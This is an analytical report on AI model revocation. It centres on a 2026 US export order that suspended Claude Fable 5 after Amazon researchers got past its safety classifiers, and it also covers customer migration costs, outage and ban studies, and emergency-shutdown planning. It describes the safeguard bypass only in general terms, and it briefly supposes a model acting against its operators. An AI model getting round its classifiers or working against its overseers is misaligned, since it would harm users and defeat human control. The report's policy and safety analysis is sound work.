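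Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026 the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

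### Friday 12 June

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found the technique for getting past its classifiers and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies'. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises a Politico report, says Jassy was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

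Accounts of Friday's events conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day asking Anthropic to pull the model. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first contacted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, around noon, and that he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later.

The best-known detail, Anthropic's 90-minute deadline, seems to come only from Anthropic's side. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1pm Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A person close to the company gave Politico the same figure in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* (Wong, 2026) also gives the figure, but with the word "reportedly",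 so the magazine was probably not the origin.

On this account, the 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30pm, before any export order existed. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), describes them as the time allowed for complying with the order, which does not fit the other reports. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost access by about 10pm. That was more than four and a half hours after the order arrived and about nine hours after the phone call.

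Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that Amodei had refused officials' requests to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," a senior White House official told Politico. The person close to Anthropic denied that the administration had offered the company any chance to cooperate voluntarily. Amodei argued on the calls that the officials had misunderstood the problem, so both sides may be describing the same conversations.

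### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because export law can treat supplying controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as a "deemed export". It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

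The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers. Blocking access by region would not have satisfied the order, because location does not distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one.

Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough either. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the restriction could reach anyone who used a model indirectly, through an internal tool, an autonomous agent or a product that calls the API. If the travel firm had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have had to know the nationality of every traveller who asked a question. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the order amounted to a blanket ban, although in theory US citizens could still use the models.

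Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic then only had to know which organisation it was serving. This worked for Mythos 5, which had a short list of approved users, but it did not help Fable 5's customers, and Lutnick left the controls on that model in place.

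### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules do not restrict. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The journal noted that the government had not published the letter to Anthropic.

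Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick invoked. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use in countries such as China and Russia.

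Mayer Brown, a law firm, found several weaknesses in the legal basis for the licence requirement. The department had previously tried to control a model's weights, not the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a customer who sends requests to Claude receives neither. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. And although the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, Lutnick applied the licence requirement to all foreigners.

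Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Members of Congress asked, in a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the 2018 act requires. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. A lawsuit takes months, but the threatened penalties applied at once, so Anthropic complied while saying publicly that the order was wrong.

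### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It called the vulnerabilities minor and said they were already known.

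Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was switched off, including one from a Chinese company.

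Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a stake in the result. It did show the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what they had found. An Amazon spokesperson declined to discuss what the company had told officials.

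### The government's case

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic little justification to respond to. Reuters reported that he wrote that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Sacks gave a fuller argument in a post on X, which the newsletter thezvi reproduces. He described Fable as Mythos with guardrails, and wrote that "if those guardrails fail, then you've exposed Mythos" to people who should not have it. He argued that because Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon in need of regulation, it had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small". He also denied that the order had anything to do with the earlier quarrel over military use.

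An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. This partly addresses Anthropic's tests, in which it found no difference between the answers in the Amazon report and those of weaker models. The officials were worried about the abilities that the safeguards were holding back, which those answers don't measure.

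The disagreement is therefore about how strongly a small breach indicates the risk of a large one. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique unlocked only harmless requests of the kind its classifiers block as a safety margin. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. According to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch and was making progress towards a universal one. That was a better reason for concern than anything known from the Amazon report, but there is no sign that officials relied on it.

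Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the June changes and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order.

### What customers lost and what they used instead

Visitors to Claude's website saw a notice that Fable 5 was unavailable. The State of AI, a small news site, wrote that sessions already under way ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. Paying businesses lost access at the same time as everyone else. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day interruption falls into a gap in many contracts because it is too long for outage credits and possibly too short to justify ending the agreement.

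Software that called Fable 5 directly needed more attention. National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools and customer systems for anything that still pointed to either model, including indirect names and automatic fallback rules. It singled out systems that automatically adopted the newest Claude model, because their owners might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

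Customers could not get round the shutdown through resellers. Anthropic had to ask AWS to switch the models off on Bedrock, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried AWS's announcement, dated the same day, that it was revoking access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a log from an outage-tracking service, lists the incident as "minor" and reproduces AWS's notice telling Bedrock customers they could continue to use every other model "in full confidence". GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on the same day and apologised. According to The State of AI, the model disappeared from Microsoft's services too.

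Security professionals objected more loudly in public than ordinary customers did. By Sunday 14 June more than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The next day Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, put the number at over 100. The signatories' argument was partly about their own work, since people who defend computer systems use these models to look for flaws. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals don't care whether they are allowed to export something.

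### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* reports that the talks ended that day with the controls still in place because officials still believed users could disable some of the guardrails. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model can have such guardrails.

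The government eventually settled for much less. Anthropic trained the new classifier, which has a claimed block rate of 99%, and says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so in the letter, and no right to notice or appeal. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

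The table shows who could use each model at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General sale | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, by about 10pm | Anthropic complies with the order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners | No customers | Approved for a set of US organisations |
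| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | General sale | The same organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

The resellers restored Fable 5 almost as quickly as they had removed it. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a developer's successful test on 1 July. GitHub announced the same day, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026), that the model was available again in Copilot.

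### A stricter Fable 5

Customers got back a slightly different product, with a new classifier that flags more harmless requests. Fable 5 had already blocked more harmless requests than earlier Claude models, and at launch Anthropic estimated that about 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Anthropic has not said how many more false alarms the new classifier raises, so customers can't tell from its announcement how serious the change is.

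The effect on a customer depends partly on how its software handles a refusal. AWS tells developers in its documentation that a blocked request to Fable 5 returns a normal response with a refusal marker, and that their software should routinely expect this. Software that checks only for error codes could mistake the refusal for a successful answer. AWS charges nothing if a classifier stops a request before the model starts, but it charges for text generated before a classifier interrupts.

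Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Under its proposal, a jailbreak would score higher the further it takes a user beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it enables, the less effort it takes to use, and the easier it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low for capability if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale might have shortened the argument in June, because the company and the government had not agreed on how to judge the finding's seriousness. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was not in the initial group, which weakens the plan's claim to be an industry standard.

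### Three days old, with a substitute at hand

Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That many people could use Fable 5, but few can have come to rely on it in three days. An engineer quoted in Fortune said some Amazon employees told colleagues they were sorry never to have tried it. A company that had spent a year adjusting its instructions and tests to one model would have much more to redo if that model were withdrawn.

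Customers also had an obvious replacement in Opus 4.8, which the same company offered through the same accounts and contracts. It already handled the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, and many customers had probably been using it the week before. Both sides said from the first weekend that they wanted Fable 5 back on sale quickly, so a customer could reasonably wait instead of rebuilding anything.

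An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have been much harder for customers to handle, because they would have had to move to another company's models all at once and on different terms. In 2025, the other suppliers of Claude could not meet even Windsurf's demand at short notice.

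## What does losing access cost a customer that depends on it?

A customer that loses the model its product depends on and has no tested replacement faces lost service, worse answers from the model it switches to, the work of adapting its product, and perhaps a higher price.

Lost service is the easiest harm to see. The travel firm's assistant returns an error, or the firm switches it off, and travellers phone instead. Worse answers from a replacement model are harder to notice. If the model misreads a cancellation rule, the traveller gets a confident wrong answer and the firm finds out when somebody complains. A firm that counts only error messages will underestimate its losses.

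Adapting the product to a new model takes time because developers write prompts, the instructions sent with each request, by trial and error for a particular model. The assistant may also use other software, for instance to look up a reservation, and the new model may send that software the wrong details. The firm has to test the new model on a large set of old questions, correct the prompts where it fails, and test again.

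A replacement model may cost more per request or use more words to give the same answer. The customer may also lose a discount or still owe the old provider money under a spending commitment.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the travel firm's assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 60% of them to one model. The provider then revokes the firm's access to that model. The firm has a fallback ready, but the fallback fails on 10% of the requests it takes over. The firm needs 20 days to adapt its prompts and finish testing a permanent replacement, which then works as well as the old model did.

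The firm loses 6,000 of the revoked model's 60,000 daily requests while it relies on the fallback. With no notice, it relies on the fallback for 20 days and loses 120,000 requests. With 5 days' notice, it can do a quarter of the work before the cut-off, so it relies on the fallback for 15 days and loses 90,000. With 76 days, the notice OpenAI gave Cursor, it finishes well before the cut-off and loses none.

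The calculation is:

lost requests = daily requests to the revoked model × the fallback's failure rate × (days needed to migrate − days of notice)

If the notice is longer than the migration, the loss is zero. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | No notice | 5 days | 30 days | 76 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 120,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback fails on 5% of requests, not 10% | 60,000 | 45,000 | 0 | 0 |
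| No fallback at all | 1,200,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Migration takes 60 days, not 20 | 360,000 | 330,000 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Revoked model handles 5% of requests, not 60% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 0 | 0 |

A working fallback prevents far more of the loss than a few days' notice. Even a fallback that fails on one request in ten prevents 90% of the loss, while 5 days' notice prevents 25%. The 30-day notice period in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms is enough for a 20-day migration but covers only half of a 60-day one.

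Some costs remain however much notice the firm gets. It has to adapt and test its prompts whether it has 5 days or 76, though more time lets it avoid overtime and rushed decisions. If the replacement model costs one cent more per request, the firm pays an extra $600 a day, or about $219,000 a year, for as long as it uses that model.

The failure rate is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance, because the firm can measure it only by sending realistic questions to the fallback and checking the answers. A firm with no reason to expect a cut-off may never do this.

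### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 gave researchers an early chance to measure the effects of losing access to a model. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy until 28 April. Because the ban came without warning and affected only one country, economists could compare Italians with people nearby who still had access.

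Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first result in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while Italy's ban on ChatGPT was still in force. They followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

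That figure came from one narrow measure, the chance that a developer would publish a software release on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, this chance averaged 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and the amount of code they submitted did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

A year later, the economists replaced this draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample of over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of output, but Italian users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks to be done). Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from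 an average of 1.42%.

Less experienced programmers (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that beginners may have trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes, which then take time to fix, but could not rule out that the chatbot simply distracted them.

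*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period, comparing 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that they gained.

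The difference in time span could explain much of this. Software takes weeks to plan, write and test, so four days may be too short for a loss to appear. A beginner might also do well for a few days without the chatbot and then get stuck on a problem it would have helped with. But the two studies also used different comparison countries and measures, which may account for some of the difference.

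Both studies probably understate what a business would lose if it lost access to the model inside its product. Italy's ban stopped people from using ChatGPT, which was only four months old. It did not affect GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and Claude and Google's Bard were also available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sudden jump in searches for VPNs, a sign that Italians got round the ban.

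Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted Italian listed companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares of the more exposed companies did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed ones. The effect was larger for smaller and newer companies.

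The 9% fall may reflect investors' fear of future restrictions more than the cost of losing a chatbot for a month. Share prices reflect expectations for many years ahead, and a month without the service is unlikely to have destroyed 9% of a company's lasting value. The shares had not noticeably recovered two months after the service returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained worried about how Italy would regulate AI. They found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

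*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, measures work more directly. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The decline was greater among analysts whose earlier reports showed more signs of AI use, which makes the loss of ChatGPT a more likely cause than an unrelated event in Italy.

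### What people do when a model disappears

Outages provide similar evidence because they also happen without notice. They are frequent enough to study. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) counted 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, nearly one a month.

Trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, according to the abstract of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025), reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). The fall was greater for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, when investors would have had something new for ChatGPT to analyse. Prices also moved less, which suggests that investors made fewer well-informed trades.

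WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small private investors' trades began to match a measure of AI sentiment soon after ChatGPT came out, and that the match faded during outages.

Investors were evidently using the model in their work, and too few switched to another within hours to hide the effect. This doesn't show that they lost money, since some probably traded later in the day and others may have avoided a bad trade.

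*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, gave up all language models for four working days and wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use one. They postponed some tasks and abandoned others. Several accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in unpolished English. Participants also underestimated how long the work would take, and one private English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

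Some participants said they understood their work better without AI and felt it was more their own. The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group, so it can describe these effects but not measure how common or large they are. Participants also lost access to every model at once, which is much harsher than a revocation by one provider. One said she would normally switch from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted another view.

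The suspension of Fable 5 was closer to an ordinary revocation, because people lost one model and kept the rest. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used it to test whether the better model had made a difference. Claude Code can record which model helped write a code change, so Hua could follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

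The Fable 5 users switched models quickly and almost completely when access was suspended. In the three days after launch, 82.3% of their pull requests (proposed code changes) named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

Hua then measured the share of pull requests that developers merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than during the suspension, after adjusting for changes in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true difference may be zero. Developers also opened pull requests at about the same rate, averaging 5.0 a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

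Fable 5 had scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tools tasks the older model can already do. If so, switching to a slightly weaker model makes little difference in everyday programming but perhaps a large one in the hardest work.

However, merging is a weak test of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own changes in 95% of cases, usually with no approval from anyone else. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. A developer who spent an extra hour correcting Opus 4.8's code before submitting it would look the same in this data as one who did not.

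In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named it. Opus 4.8 may have been good enough, but the stricter classifier may also have discouraged people, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned. Since these developers had used Fable 5 for three days at most, the study cannot show what they would have lost after a year of use.

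### Moving a product to another model

A programmer at a keyboard can adjust when a new model misunderstands a request, but a product sends prompts written months earlier, and nobody checks each answer before the product's users see it. Most evidence about moving products to a new model comes from companies whose provider retired a model on schedule. These companies had notice, but they still had to do the same testing and rewriting as after a revocation.

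*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes one company's method for replacing a model that is being retired. Retirements have forced a replacement roughly every 12 months, affecting every product built on the old model. The new model has to be good enough for existing customers, fast enough in each region and not much more expensive. A good candidate may do badly with prompts written for the old model, so the company has to do some of the rewriting before it can compare candidates fairly and choose one.

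The only figures for how long it takes to move to a new model come from a company called Tursio. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tursio's first move took a couple of months, and a structured method later cut this to a couple of weeks. The company runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts for those that fail, and repeats until all pass. It then checks the current workload and adds any new failures to the test set.

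A firm that has never migrated might need a couple of months, as Tursio did at first, which is much longer than a 30-day notice period. A firm with a good test set could finish within 30 days, but not within the five days that Windsurf had. Tursio's experience alone is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that preparing a test set in advance reduces the notice a firm needs by several weeks.

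*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) measured how well prompts transfer between models. The study shortened prompts containing worked examples to the minimum that one model needed, then ran each shortened prompt ten times on every other model in a group of six. Prompts shortened for a small model, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other five. Those shortened for a larger model, Mistral Small 24B, averaged 88.8%. Prompts shortened for each of the remaining four models failed on at least one other model.

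A prompt can therefore work on a different model, but its author cannot assume it will. The shortened prompts were also a special case, since a travel firm's instructions may run to many pages and include connections to booking software. Even so, the 88.8% average is close to the 90% success rate in the invented example, so a 10% failure rate is plausible for a fallback running on unadapted prompts.

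### Do fallbacks fail together?

A fallback model doesn't help if the same event makes both it and the main model unavailable. On 3 September 2026, users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, showed reports about OpenAI beginning at 10:56am Eastern time and reports about Cloudflare at 11:12am (Geo News, *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages*, 2026). The cause was not clear.

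Cloudflare is an obvious possible cause of the September outages because it carries traffic for competing AI companies, including Anthropic. Oh and colleagues note that a major Cloudflare outage in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT. But in September, complaints about OpenAI started 16 minutes before complaints about Cloudflare. This may be because more people use ChatGPT directly and so noticed its failure sooner. Or ChatGPT may have failed for its own reasons, and its users may have overloaded the other services by switching to them.

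Downdetector counts complaints, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how many requests failed. The data may also exaggerate how far a problem spread, since people may blame the wrong company when an app stops working. Other outages seem to stay within one provider. AzerNEWS's *Claude AI suffers major outage as users report problems* reports more than 10,000 complaints in under an hour about Claude alone.

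*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of those involving language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents and recommended more automatic failover, which moves requests to another system when one breaks. Failover helps only if the other system does not depend on the same broken part. A firm that uses models from two makers on one cloud platform is protected against a dispute with either maker, but not against a failure of the platform.

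The table applies this to the kinds of interruption covered so far.

| What goes wrong | Older model from the same provider | Same model through a reseller | Another provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider withdraws one model | Works | Usually fails, as in June 2026 | Works |
| Provider closes the customer's account | Fails | May work, if the reseller runs its own accounts | Works |
| Provider has an outage | Often fails | May work, if the reseller runs its own servers | Works, if it has spare capacity |
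| A shared network or cloud platform fails | May fail | May fail | May fail |

A revocation is easier to handle than a large outage in one respect, because other providers keep running. The difficulty is getting enough capacity from them, as Windsurf found when it turned to other suppliers of Claude. If a provider withdrew a very popular model, many customers would turn to its competitors on the same day, and nobody has tested whether those competitors could serve them all.

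### Phasing Claude out of US federal agencies

The largest attempt to remove a model from organisations already using it began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, as part of the quarrel over military use. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that agencies that had already built it into their work got six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it.

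The government ordered its own staff to stop using Anthropic's models, while Anthropic was willing to keep serving most agencies, so this was not a revocation. But an agency that loses a model this way has the same problem as a customer whose provider cuts it off. Six months is much longer than any notice period described so far.

Most agencies didn't wait to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff only in December, told them within hours that it was disabling the service. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending its use. The Federal Housing Finance Agency announced the same for itself and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot As Federal Agencies Retreat* (2026).

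Programmers were the easiest to move. A Treasury spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that roughly 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding and that migration had "proceeded easily". The engineers moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were testing Grok. The spokesman was unlikely to criticise the president's order, but the account fits Hua's finding that developers moved between Claude models with little visible loss.

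The State Department's StateChat, an internal chatbot that thousands of staff use to summarise, draft and translate, was a harder case. It kept running because the department had built it to work with several models. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the order showed this was the right decision.

The available replacement was an older model. An internal State Department memo, obtained by Reuters, said StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called that model outdated and the change hardly an upgrade. Staff kept the service but probably got worse answers on some tasks. The department has not published a comparison, so the size of any loss is unknown.

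NASA's position was less certain, because FedScoop could not establish whether the agency's two Claude chatbots had another model to switch to. One was a trial that helped staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center edit documents and understand code, and the other was planned for the Langley Research Center. Neither was an essential service, so a delay would have inconvenienced some staff and wasted some development work.

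Price may have mattered as well. Health and Human Services got Claude under an agreement in which Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year. A replacement without a similar discount would cost far more.

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June, nearly four months into the government's phase-out of Claude, that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's newest restricted model. The model was two weeks old, so parts of the agency had started using a new Anthropic product while the government was supposedly giving up the old ones. The headline links the loss to the supply-chain dispute, although the export order had also switched the model off.

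The six months ran out in late August. In mid-September the General Services Administration extended its $1 deal for Claude until 31 October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). In February the agency had said it was removing Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule and its testing platform. The government was still prepared to buy a product it had ordered every agency to stop using, though the extension does not show how many agencies accepted the offer.

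The phase-out shows less about how losing access affects customers than its scale suggests. Many agencies had used Claude for only months, and for coding help or general office work, where competing products do much the same job. The agencies described how quickly they switched, but not how much staff time it took or how often the new tools failed. The strongest finding is the contrast between StateChat, which could switch because its builders had prepared for several models, and NASA's chatbots, which may have had no alternative model to switch to.

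### How many customers could switch?

None of these studies measures how many firms keep a second model ready. According to a 2025 estimate, ChatGPT receives 77% of all traffic to generative AI services. This shows that people's use is concentrated on one provider, but not whether their employers have an alternative.

Counting a firm's suppliers could also mislead. A firm that uses OpenAI's models to write emails and Anthropic's to write code has two suppliers, but it has no fallback for either unless it has tested each one's models on the other's work. It would be more useful to ask firms what proportion of their requests they could move to another provider within a day, and when they last tried.

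Keeping a fallback ready also costs money. If each provider retires a model about once a year, a firm using models from two providers has two migrations a year instead of one, and must check that both models still give acceptable answers. A small firm might reasonably decide that revocation is too unlikely to justify this. In the invented example, a fallback saves 1.08 million requests if the provider revokes access without notice. If the firm thinks there is a 5% chance of that in any year, the expected saving is 54,000 requests a year, about half a day's traffic.

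Outages are much more common than revocations. ChatGPT has nearly one full outage a month in US trading hours alone, so a firm that answers customers all day has a reason to maintain a second provider even if it never expects to lose its account. Using the fallback several times a year also lets the firm see how often it fails.

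## Could revocation stop a dangerous model already in wide use?

None of the cut-offs described so far stopped a widely used model while it was doing serious harm. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and the government acted on what it feared the model might do. An emergency shutdown, a rapid withdrawal to stop serious harm from a model already in use, might have to work on a model that thousands of products depend on, while people still disagree about what went wrong.

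The chances that revocation would work depend on the source of the danger. A customer may be misusing a sound model, someone may have found a flaw in the model, or the model may be acting against the people who run it. In each case, somebody has to detect the problem, confirm it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Some of the harm may continue afterward.

### The 2023 plan and what became of it

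In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out an early plan for such emergencies, borrowing from how companies respond to computer break-ins. A provider can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. It can combine these measures, and it should decide in advance what evidence would trigger each one.

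The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In one of the paper's invented cases, a model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning. When complaints rise, the system automatically suspends access for everyone except a list of essential users, and by five the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader checks the company's instructions and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was responsible.

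Later work has mostly extended this plan. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates it and describes the measures as points on a spectrum. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the industry's incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and recommends exercises and tested instructions, much as O'Brien and colleagues did three years earlier.

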